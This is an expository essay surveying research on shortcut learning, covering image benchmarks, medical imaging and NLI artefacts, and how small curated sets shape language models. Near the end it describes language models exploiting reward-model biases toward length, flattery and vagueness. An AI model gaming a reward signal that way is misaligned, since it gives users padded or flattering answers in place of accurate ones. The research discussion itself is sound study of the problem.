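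In images, a feature can be more available simply because it is larger. The team drew a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. A standard image network relied too heavily on the circle when it was four times as large as the square, even if the circle's colour was the less accurate predictor. This may be why models so often use backgrounds, which tend to fill more of a photograph than the object does.

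The usual test with photographs is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. In its training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so the few mismatched birds have little effect. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with minimising the error of the worst group. A group is a combination of label and artefact, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

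Hermann and colleagues sampled images from Waterbirds so that the bird predicted the correct label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background did. By the log-odds formula, a 99% feature has a weight of 4.60, so the best classifier would follow the bird even when a background that was correct 95% of the time pointed to the other label. But as the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy rose for birds on matching backgrounds and fell for birds on mismatched ones, by much more than the best classifier's would. Accuracy on mismatched birds improved when the team enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took away the background's colour. They saw the same pattern in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

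Availability and predictivity are hard to separate completely. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that an artefact's measured availability in trained networks increased with its correlation with the label. Selection that strengthens this correlation may therefore make the artefact both more informative and easier to learn.

### Several rules that fit equally well

In the experiment with stars and moons, models that relied on position, shape or the number of white pixels would all have passed the held-out test. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. Such a procedure does not favour the model with the right rule, even if one exists.

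They tested this by training the same model repeatedly and changing only details that should not matter, such as the random seed, which sets things like the network's starting values. The copies did equally well on held-out data but could differ widely on stress tests, which use specially chosen or altered inputs. The team found such differences in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records. If the training data had forced the models to use an artefact, every copy would probably have failed in the same way.

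Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found that networks of different designs all relied on the same simple feature. The two findings are compatible if chance matters mainly when features are about equally easy to learn, though neither team tested that.

How much accuracy a developer loses by avoiding an artefact depends on why the model uses it. In the two-feature example, a developer who made the model use the core feature instead would lose ten points of held-out accuracy. When the training procedure is merely underspecified, a model that does not use the artefact may be just as accurate, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that steering training towards such a model need not reduce held-out accuracy.

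### Background features that don't predict the label

In all these explanations, the harmful feature is assumed to be correlated with the label in the training data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that networks also learn features uncorrelated with the label, and that this accounts for much of their failure on new kinds of data.

The proposed explanation depends on how ReLU units learn. A unit that responds mostly to cows is inactive for most pictures of camels, so those pictures hardly affect its weights. Each picture of a cow strengthens the unit's response to whatever the picture contains, including a type of background equally common in pictures of cows and camels. In a linear network, pictures of camels would reduce the weight for that background by the same amount. Without that correction, the ReLU unit comes to depend on the background, and its output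 changes when the background does.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network can fail when the backgrounds change, even if the core features predict the label perfectly and the background is unrelated to the label. The network still does well on new examples from the same source as its training data.

They also experimented with real images, using six pretrained models, including versions of CLIP, which stay unusually accurate when the data changes. For each model, they trained a new network of the same design to reproduce its internal representation of every training image. They then fitted a linear classifier to the representations from each network. The copies did about as well as the originals on held-out images. But on unfamiliar images from ImageNet-based tests, they closed only about half of the gap between ordinary models and the originals, and they did worse still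 on two other datasets, iWildCam and DomainNet.

The researchers argue that spurious correlations can't explain this gap, since any correlation in the original's descriptions should affect the copy equally. This argument is not quite conclusive, because the copy could learn a shortcut that the original never used. In a narrow set of training images, for example, the background might predict how the original describes an object even if the original ignores the background.

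An experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues shows that a feature can lower a model's accuracy without predicting the label. They added a line to one colour channel of every training photograph, whatever its label, and made the line brighter in the test photographs, as a camera fault might. A standard network's accuracy fell by at least 27%. They attributed the drop to the geometry of the data rather than to contamination, but the practical consequence is the same. Because the line does not predict the label, it is not an artefact by the definition used here, and a developer who checked every combination of label and attribute would find nothing wrong.

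### Shortcuts in language models

In language inference, the feature researchers have tested most directly is word overlap between premise and hypothesis. HANS, a dataset McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, consists of sentence pairs where overlap is misleading half the time. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored about 84% on MultiNLI itself but about 52% on HANS, where guessing would score 50%.

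Models fail on HANS, where word overlap is misleading, but they could also fail because its sentences are unusual. Ravuru and Srivastava's rewriting test is more direct. When they removed word overlap, the predicted probability of entailment fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on how they defined overlap. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by about 8 points. In a sample of 100 rewritten examples, 94 still had the correct label.

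The pattern with the strongest link to a label was the only one that neither BERT nor RoBERTa reliably used. It pairs a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis, and it raises the odds of a contradiction tenfold. The researchers conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model will use it. However, removing the pattern lowered the predicted probability by 7 points on average, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm an effect.

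They also tested classifiers for toxic online comments. When they removed words for religious, racial or other social groups, the predicted probability that a comment was toxic fell by 43 to 52 percentage points. BERT classified 93% of comments correctly overall, but only 59% in the worst of 16 groups of comments, defined by toxicity and the identity mentioned.

Those effects are upper limits, because the rewriting removed all the suspicious patterns in a comment at once. A comment that contained both a group's name and the word "idiot" lost both. The patterns also included insults, which are good evidence of toxicity rather than artefacts.

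### Does large-scale pretraining remove the problem?

One objection to the third premise is that developers now usually start from a model pretrained on a large, varied collection of data. Such a model may have core features that a small network trained on a narrow subset would never learn. Zhang and colleagues describe pretraining on more diverse data as the most effective known way to improve performance on unfamiliar data. They note that earlier comparisons had found no specialised training algorithm significantly better than ordinary training.

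CLIP is the best-known example. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which CLIP stayed robust after researchers removed images similar to the test images from its pretraining data, which suggests that having seen such images does not fully explain its robustness.

The two-feature example suggests why pretraining helps and where it might stop helping. If pretraining raises the core feature's accuracy from 85% to 99%, that feature's weight rises from 1.73 to 4.60, and the best rule no longer follows the artefact. But where the input doesn't contain enough information to do better than 85%, as may be true of some skin lesions, the artefact remains the better clue however good the pretraining is. A model may also fail to use good core features even when it has them, as the Waterbirds results for ImageNet-pretrained networks show.

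Pretraining collections also have their own correlations. For each kind of animal, CounterAnimal, a test set from 2024, contains photographs with two types of background, chosen because CLIP was much less accurate on one than on the other. Other versions of CLIP had trouble with the same backgrounds, while models trained on ImageNet were much less affected. Choosing the backgrounds this way biases the comparison against CLIP, but earlier tests were biased the other way because they targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Larger models and better pretraining data reduced the problem.

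The 2026 results from Ravuru and Srivastava are also mixed. RoBERTa, which had much more pretraining than BERT, scored about 74% on HANS after the same fine-tuning, compared with BERT's 52%. It did not use three of the contradiction patterns that BERT used. Ravuru and Srivastava write that stronger pretraining "defeats lexical-overlap heuristics", but in their own rewriting test RoBERTa still relied on all three measures of word overlap.

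On toxic comments, RoBERTa's accuracy in the worst group was 56%, slightly lower than BERT's 59%. RoBERTa seems to have learned more about how sentences work from its additional pretraining, but this didn't weaken the link between mentions of a demographic group and toxicity. Both models are small and old by today's standards, so these results don't show how far a current large language model would rely on the same patterns after fine-tuning.

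## Why held-out tests miss the problem

BERT's average accuracy on toxic comments hid how badly it did on its worst group, because comments that break the usual pattern are rare in a test set drawn from the same source as the training data. The fourth premise is that held-out tests generally miss shortcuts for this reason.

### What a held-out test measures

Let q be the share of examples in which an artefact matches the label. A model's overall accuracy is then

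accuracy = q × (accuracy where the artefact matches) + (1 − q) × (accuracy where it does not)

Suppose one model relies partly on the artefact and scores 98% where it matches the label and 40% where it doesn't. A second model ignores the artefact and scores 90% everywhere. If the artefact matches the label in 95% of the subset, the first model scores 95.1% on held-out examples and looks better. If the artefact is uninformative in the target task, matching the label half the time, the first model scores 69% and the second scores 90%. With these numbers, a developer who picks the model with the higher held-out score will pick the wrong one whenever the artefact matches the label in more than about 86% of the subset.

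A bigger held-out set doesn't help. Going from 1,000 test examples to 100,000 cuts the margin of error on the first model's score from about 1.3 points to about 0.13, but both estimates centre on 95.1%. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) states a more general formal proposition that the model with the lowest possible error on a whole distribution, not just on a sample from it, can be nearly perfect there and fail on another.

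Held-out tests also miss features that never vary in the subset. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) illustrates this with photographs of faces. When everyone in the training photographs had black hair, the model became less confident about people with grey hair. When hair colour was correlated with gender in training and the researchers reversed the correlation in the test, the model's predictions reversed too. A held-out test would have missed both problems, although only the second involves an artefact.

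Systematic labelling errors cause a similar problem, because a model is marked correct when it repeats an error that is also in the test labels. *The Achilles Heel of AI* cites a 2021 finding that large models trained on noisy labels often appeared more accurate than smaller ones because they had learned to copy such errors.

A developer can score any counterexamples in a held-out set separately, but only if they know what the artefact is, and there may be very few to score. When Won and colleagues tied tumours to the strength of the scanner's magnet, there were none. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested several methods of correcting models and chose their settings by average accuracy across groups in the validation data. These scores considerably overestimated accuracy on the final test. If a minority group has only two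 validation examples, a long search over settings can turn up a model that gets both right by luck. On one version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the settings chosen by validation score generalised worse than others the researchers had tried.

An external test helps because other people collected its examples, so q is likely to be different. Communications of the ACM compares the two kinds of test to the internal and external validity of a clinical trial, whose results can hold for its carefully selected subjects but not for ordinary patients. But the examples in an external test may also be harder, or labelled to another standard, so a lower external score is weak evidence of a shortcut unless someone rules out these causes.

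### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to separate these causes. It describes new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, built from the same sources and by the same procedures as the originals. If held-out accuracy reliably predicts accuracy even on new pictures of the same kind, models should score about the same on the old and new sets.

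For ImageNet, the team took pictures that people had uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals, and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same task as before. For CIFAR-10, they took new pictures from the larger collection it came from, and two of the researchers did the labelling that paid students had done originally. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 pictures and the new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000. Every model did worse on the new sets than on the original test sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

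| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | A ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |

A looser measure counts a model as right if the correct category is among its five best guesses. On that measure, the best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the level of the best competition entry of 2013, so the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

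Recht and colleagues divided the difference between old and new scores into three parts. The first is chance, which they ruled out because random variation in a test of 10,000 pictures is only about one point either way. The second is what they call adaptivity. Researchers had used the same test pictures for nearly a decade to decide which models to keep, so the models might have come to suit those particular pictures. If so, recent models should have lost the most, since they had benefited from the most rounds of selection, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Each point gained on the old test went with 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of CIFAR-10 alone, had found the same pattern, with drops of 4 to 10 points.

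That left the third part, a difference between the old and new pictures themselves. The team suspected that this difference was related to the workers' votes. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who say it shows the given category. The new ImageNet set had an average selection frequency of 73%, close to the original's 71%. The team also built two more sets from the same pool of candidates. In one, at least 70% of workers had selected each picture, and accuracy was only 3.2 points lower than on the original. The other used the ten most-selected pictures in each category, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. Across the three new sets, the method of choosing among correctly labelled pictures from one website changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the accuracy range of all the neural networks in the study newer than AlexNet.

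Recht and colleagues concluded that the models could not generalise to slightly harder pictures. In a small check on CIFAR-10, people's average accuracy was not significantly lower on the new pictures that the models most often misclassified.

### Noisy votes

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the new ImageNet pictures were harder because the old and new sets didn't really match in selection frequency. Recht's team had shown each picture to about ten workers, so each measured frequency was only an estimate of the frequency that a very large number of workers would give.

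Engstrom and colleagues use coins to explain the problem. Someone has a pile of coins that always land heads and wants to find matching ones in a pile of fair coins. They flip every fair coin ten times and keep those that land heads each time, about one in a thousand. The kept coins have the same record as the trick coins, but on the next ten flips they will land heads about half the time. Likewise, most Flickr candidates had a low true selection frequency, so if eight workers out of ten accepted a candidate, its true frequency was probably lower than that. An ImageNet picture with the same result had passed an earlier vote, so its true frequency was more likely to be that high.

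In their simplified mathematical model, if n workers judge each picture, a share n/(n + α + β) of the chosen pictures has the intended distribution of selection frequencies and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. Here α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in that pool. If both are 2, the intended share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40, and adding more workers raises it further but never to 100%.

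Engstrom's team then showed each picture from both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet's pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the team admitted only workers with a good record. But the workers could not tell which set a picture came from, so the gap between the two figures should be reliable. The team also found the bias in the original votes. When they repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

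Engstrom and colleagues next estimated how accurate the models would have been if the sets had matched. Reweighting the new pictures by their remeasured frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Noise in the 40 votes still affects that estimate, and two standard ways of correcting for it gave 4.6 and 3.6. They prefer the last figure, which has a margin of error of 1.5 points. They suspect that some of the remainder is also due to the voting, because some workers accept more pictures than others regardless of what they are shown, and because two groups of workers, several years apart, have accepted ImageNet's pictures.

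After the correction, each point gained on the old test goes with a gain of 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, so there is no longer clear evidence for the original finding that better models lose less on the new test.

The two teams agree that accuracy depends heavily on selection frequency. Engstrom's correction indicates that a faithful copy of ImageNet's test would give mostly similar scores. For someone who wants to classify unfiltered photographs, the uncorrected drop is a better estimate of how much accuracy will fall, and may even be too small. Recht and colleagues calculated that they could have built an even harder test from correctly labelled Flickr pictures that most workers had selected.

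However, neither study shows that the models used an artefact. A picture may be hard because the object is small or half hidden, which would make it hard even for a model that used no shortcuts. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores how strongly a trained network associates a picture with the wrong classes. It finds that external test sets contain more pictures with high scores, which accounts for much of the drop in accuracy. One proposed reason for a high score is a misleading background, such as the sea behind something that isn't a ship. Some pictures may therefore be hard because they lack the cues that the training pictures usually supplied.

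### ObjectNet

Researchers have to vary such cues on purpose to test for them directly. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) is a test set in which background, rotation and viewpoint are random, so none of them should predict what the object is.

The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects at home. Each worker chose an object they owned from a short list, and a phone app then showed them which of four rooms to take it to, which of 50 rotations to use, and whether to photograph it from above, from the side or at an angle. The instructions showed a rotating box in place of the object, because a picture of a chair might have influenced which chair people chose. Workers could hold a pose to within about 20 degrees.

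Of 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers, 50,000 passed the checks. Nearly a quarter of the photographs were of a screen, because workers who didn't have an object had photographed a picture of one. The researchers removed these partly because they are very easy for models.

ObjectNet covers 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), 18,574 ObjectNet photographs are in these shared categories. Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained networks, dating from 2012 to 2018, on the shared categories and found that they performed 40–45% worse than on ImageNet. The shared categories are only slightly harder than average within ImageNet, so the choice of categories can't explain the drop. Most objects were in the centre of the picture and in full view, so the scenes weren't especially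 difficult in other ways either.

The main objection, from *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), is that the team gave the networks whole photographs, many showing several objects, although the networks were built to name only one. A network that answers "table" when the label is "teapot" may have correctly named another object in the photograph. Cropping the photographs to the labelled objects improved accuracy, but most of the drop remained.

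ObjectNet randomises background, rotation and viewpoint, but its pictures differ from ImageNet's in other ways too. They are phone photographs taken indoors, while ImageNet's are pictures that people chose to put online. Some correlations remain in ObjectNet because some objects are harder to pose than others and some are usually the same colour. The drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet therefore doesn't measure the effect of the three randomised factors alone.

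*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tested the effect of rotation alone by showing computer-modelled objects upright and turned, with no background. The researchers chose half of the turned pictures because one particular network misclassified them, so the fair comparison uses the other half. On that half, people were right nearly 100% of the time, and the best network trained only on images was right 82% of the time. Most models that combine vision and language also did much worse than people, although Google's Gemini did not. An unusual pose is enough to cause errors in many networks, and ImageNet's held-out test has few unusual poses.

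### Medical images

Medical studies come closer to showing that a particular artefact inflated a held-out score. In the study by Zech and colleagues, a rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored nearly as well as the pneumonia network did on held-out data.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) found a shortcut using only the original data. They tested a network trained on the NIH films to detect a collapsed lung, and marked which of the positive test films showed a chest drain. About 80% did. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so the overall figure overstated how well it did on untreated patients.

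This result qualifies the fourth premise. The held-out set contained the counterexamples, but nobody noticed them because the labels didn't record drains. Finding the problem required someone who could read the films and suspected the drains.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Early on, no hospital had published many films of both infected and uninfected patients, so developers took positive films from one collection and negative films from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on such combined data for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, the study that swapped the markers between films. The networks were close to perfect on held-out films but much worse on films from other hospitals. The researchers also warn that a good score on external films would not have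 ruled out shortcuts, because some shortcuts work in more than one hospital.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed the wider literature in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*. They identified 2,212 studies from roughly the first nine months of 2020, kept 415 after a first screening and 62 after a quality check, and judged that none of the models in those 62 was of potential clinical use. Some studies had used films of young children as their examples of patients without COVID-19, so a network could do well by telling children from adults. Others used public collections assembled from earlier ones, in which the same films could appear under new names, so a supposedly external test might overlap with the training data.

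The review shows that a high held-out score was weak evidence that these models were usable. It does not show that all 62 had learned shortcuts, because its verdict also reflects small samples, missing details and other faults.

### Accuracy on the line

A held-out score that is too high can still be useful for choosing between models. If every model loses about ten points on new data, the one with the best held-out score is still the best choice. This happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test, where the ranking of the models barely changed. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported the same pattern for a range of other tests in *Accuracy on the Line*, and the pattern is now known by that title.

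The line is straightest on what statisticians call a probit scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how it could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty, which follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each model has a single level of skill, s. If Φ is the cumulative bell curve and a model's chance of getting a picture of difficulty τ right is Φ(s − τ), then its accuracy on the whole test is

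accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, the inverse of Φ, accuracy rises linearly with skill on any test, whatever its μ and σ. The accuracies of many models on two tests therefore also fall on a straight line when plotted against each other. A harder test has a higher μ, which lowers every score without changing the models' order. Recht and colleagues present this only as one possible explanation for the pattern.

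The argument against the fourth premise is that harmful artefacts must be rare, because the line relating held-out scores to external scores usually slopes upwards. If artefacts mattered much in practice, the models that exploited them most would have high held-out scores and low external ones, and the line would bend or slope downwards.

This argument has two gaps. The line compares models with one another, so it can only reveal a shortcut that some models use more than others. If all the models rely equally on the same background, just as Shah and colleagues' networks all relied on the same simple feature, they will lose accuracy together and keep the same ranking. The models in such comparisons may also be too similar. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) used a more diverse set of models and found that a fraction of real datasets did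 not show the usual positive relationship.

### What the average hides

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third objection, that the upward slope can come from averaging. In an invented example, model A scores 90% on held-out films and model B scores 80%. On 1,000 films from another hospital, A gets 800 right and B gets 740, so A still looks better. But the 1,000 films could consist of 770 on which A gets 600 right and B gets 620, and 230 on which A gets 200 right and B gets 120. B is then more accurate on the group that makes up more than three-quarters of the films, and A scores higher overall only because of its lead on the other 230.

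Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such groups in real data by training between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several tasks, varying their design, pretraining and settings. They recorded each model's held-out accuracy and which external examples it got right. An algorithm, OODSelect, then searched for a set of external examples, of a given size, on which models with higher held-out accuracy tended to be less accurate. It chose the examples using some of the models, and the researchers measured the result on others.

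The strength of the relationship is measured as a correlation, from −1 to 1. The table gives the largest set of examples found for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Task | External examples | Largest set with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (any finding or none) | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumours in tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
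| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tumours in tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Animals photographed by automatic cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The most striking result comes from chest X-ray models trained on four public collections, including CheXpert and the NIH films, and tested on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. Across all the external films, the correlation between in-distribution and external accuracy was 0.86, which looks like accuracy on the line. On the 55,000 selected films it was −0.60. The models that did better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest or certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

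For the wildlife cameras, the correlation was 0.89 over all pictures and −0.77 over 1,000 selected by an algorithm. The pictures it left out resembled the training data. One, for example, showed a bobcat centred in the frame in daylight. The selected pictures included half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots taken at night. This fits the idea that the models relied on cues such as daylight.

An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation is likely to find one somewhere, so Salaudeen and colleagues compared their selected sets with controls. Random sets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. Sets of the examples that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, which they take as evidence that their method wasn't just collecting difficult or mislabelled examples. The results also held when they selected examples using one family of network designs and tested them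 on another, although the correlations changed in strength.

The check for wrong labels is less convincing than the others. In a task with two labels, a more accurate model will disagree with a wrong label more often, so a group of mislabelled films would produce a negative correlation. Examples that nearly every model gets wrong can't test for this, because they hardly distinguish good models from bad ones. The programs that label X-rays from reports may also follow slightly different rules in different collections. Wrong labels could account for some of the effect, though they are unlikely to explain most of 55,000 films.

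Public accounts of the work have overstated the evidence. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst model for 6–75% of the new data. The experiments found a negative correlation across many models, so models that did better on average tended to do worse on those examples. This does not mean that the single best model came last. The paper's two versions also differ on how common the effect is. Salaudeen and colleagues write in one abstract that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of averaging, and in the conference version that it "can be".

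Even so, the result undermines the inference that artefacts are rare when models show accuracy on the line. It also limits what a single external score can establish. A developer who tested the X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR in the usual way would have seen nothing wrong with choosing the one with the best held-out score. Finding the affected patients took 1,800 models and tens of thousands of labelled films from the new hospital. Even then, the selected examples are not always easy to interpret. For the tissue slides, too little was recorded about each image to say what the selected ones had in common.

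Salaudeen and colleagues also tested general vision-language models, which they did not train on any of these tasks. The correlation on the selected examples was positive for every image task, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers caution against concluding that such models avoid the shortcuts. The models had either trained on neither set of images, so both tests were external, or had already seen both sets on the web, so neither test was external.

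## Small curated sets in language-model training

General language models are usually trained on a large part of the web before they are given any labelled examples. Researchers worked out the four premises on models that learned mostly from the labelled subset. In a language model, the subset comes late and is tiny compared with the web data, so any marks in it have to compete with everything the model has already learned.

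Developers use small curated sets of demonstrations to fine-tune language models. The model still predicts the next word, but now in good answers to prompts, so the label is in effect the whole answer. Developers also use preference data to train a second model, called the reward model, to score the answer people preferred above the one they rejected. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Finally, they train small classifiers on labelled samples to choose which web pages go into pretraining or to detect harmful requests once the model is in use.

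### A thousand good examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for small sets in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers. Three-quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote most of the rest in a uniform tone. Human judges rated the model's answer as good as GPT-4's or better on 43% of the test prompts. The researchers concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format and manner to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

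Two projects from 2025 extended the idea to mathematics. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues started with about 59,000 questions, each with a worked solution written by a Google model. They dropped questions that existing models could already answer, then chose 1,000 of the rest, spreading them across subjects and favouring long solutions. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set and tested it on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It answered 15 correctly. The same model trained on all 59,000 examples answered 16, and one trained on a random 1,000 answered 11. A gap of four questions is weak evidence for the selection method, but it is notable that the 1,000 selected examples came within one question of the full set.

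In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues trained the same starting model on 817 examples and reported 57.1% on the AIME. When they trained an older Qwen model on those examples, it solved only about a tenth of the problems. Their explanation is that the small set works only if the model already has the mathematical knowledge from pretraining and needs to be shown how to lay out a long argument.

A thousand examples are enough to bring out an ability the model already has from someone else's pretraining. I would put most weight on the comparison of the two Qwen models, since they were trained on the same curated set and differed only in their pretraining.

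Later work supports the reply and limits the claim. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that scores on reasoning tasks kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, roughly as a power law, which would be odd if fine-tuning taught only style. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, sorted AIME questions by difficulty and found that 500 to 1,000 examples were enough for the medium questions. On the hard questions, accuracy rose slowly with more data and levelled off at about 65%, and models still solved almost none of the hardest. They also found that carefully curating a small set helped little, while adding data helped far more.

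The tests may also be unreliable. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard test that both s1 and LIMO used. The model completed the remaining text word for word for more than half of the problems, but for none in a newer set. s1 and LIMO used a larger, related model, so this result doesn't show that their scores were inflated. But test problems that are absent from the 1,000 curated examples can still be in the pretraining data, so a held-out test can fail in a way that the older image studies hardly had to consider.

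### Copying the manner of a better model

A cheap way to get a fine-tuning set is to collect a stronger model's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT's text. At first the results looked excellent. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

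On automatic tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, however, the imitators closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well. Adding more imitation data barely helped, but starting from a larger model helped a good deal. The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which the crowd workers, who seldom checked the facts, took as a sign of accuracy.

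Here, the judges relied on the shortcut as much as the model did. ChatGPT's fluent, orderly answers were usually correct, so style predicted accuracy in the answers people were used to reading. Fine-tuning broke that link by giving the model only the style. This could happen even if the curated answers contained no errors.

Imitation did work for narrow purposes. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions resembling one factual test improved considerably on that test. This fits the view that a small set can teach a specific task without changing the general ability gained in pretraining. The finding also bears on LIMA, whose main result came from human preferences between answers. Those preferences are good evidence that the model had learned to behave like an assistant, but weaker evidence that its answers were as accurate as GPT-4's.

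### Reward models and long answers

If human judges respond to manner, a reward model trained on their choices will probably learn to do so too. Most reward models use a simple formula. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores until these chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Suppose two answers are equally good, and the reward model gives the longer one an extra 0.4 for its length. The formula then gives a 60% chance that people choose the longer answer, which is a mild preference. But a language model that trains to maximise the score gains 0.4 every time it writes the longer answer, so it will always write the longer one unless something prevents it. A small bias that would cause only a few more mistakes in a classifier can therefore change nearly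 every answer when it is in a reward model.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that much of the improvement in reward during training came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only length, they reproduced most of the gains over the starting model.

People do prefer longer answers to some extent. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) added length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to the formula that ranks the models. Length had by far the largest effect. Once they corrected for style, some small models that write long answers fell in the ranking. The correction doesn't separate padding from useful detail, though, and a longer answer may be better because it covers more. Like the word "amazing"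 in a film review, length is a partly reliable sign of quality, and how much it should count depends on what the developer wants.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) changed one property of an answer at a time: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Preference models chose the altered answer in more than 60% of cases, and their choices disagreed with people's in about 40%. Across the five properties, the average correlation was −0.12 with human choices and 0.36 with the models' choices. Comparing an answer with its rewritten version gives stronger evidence than ranking real answers, because most of the content stays the same.

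The same team then fine-tuned the models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted property was marked as the worse one. The average disagreement with people fell, but only from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on a standard test of reward models held up.

### Filters that learn from a small sample

Developers also use small labelled samples to choose pretraining data. They usually gather documents that somebody considers good, take a random sample of web pages, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. They then score billions of pages with the classifier and keep the highest-scoring ones. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues trained their classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples drawn from answers to instructions and from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. They kept the top 10% of pages, and the resulting model did much better on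 standard tests than models trained on less strictly filtered text.

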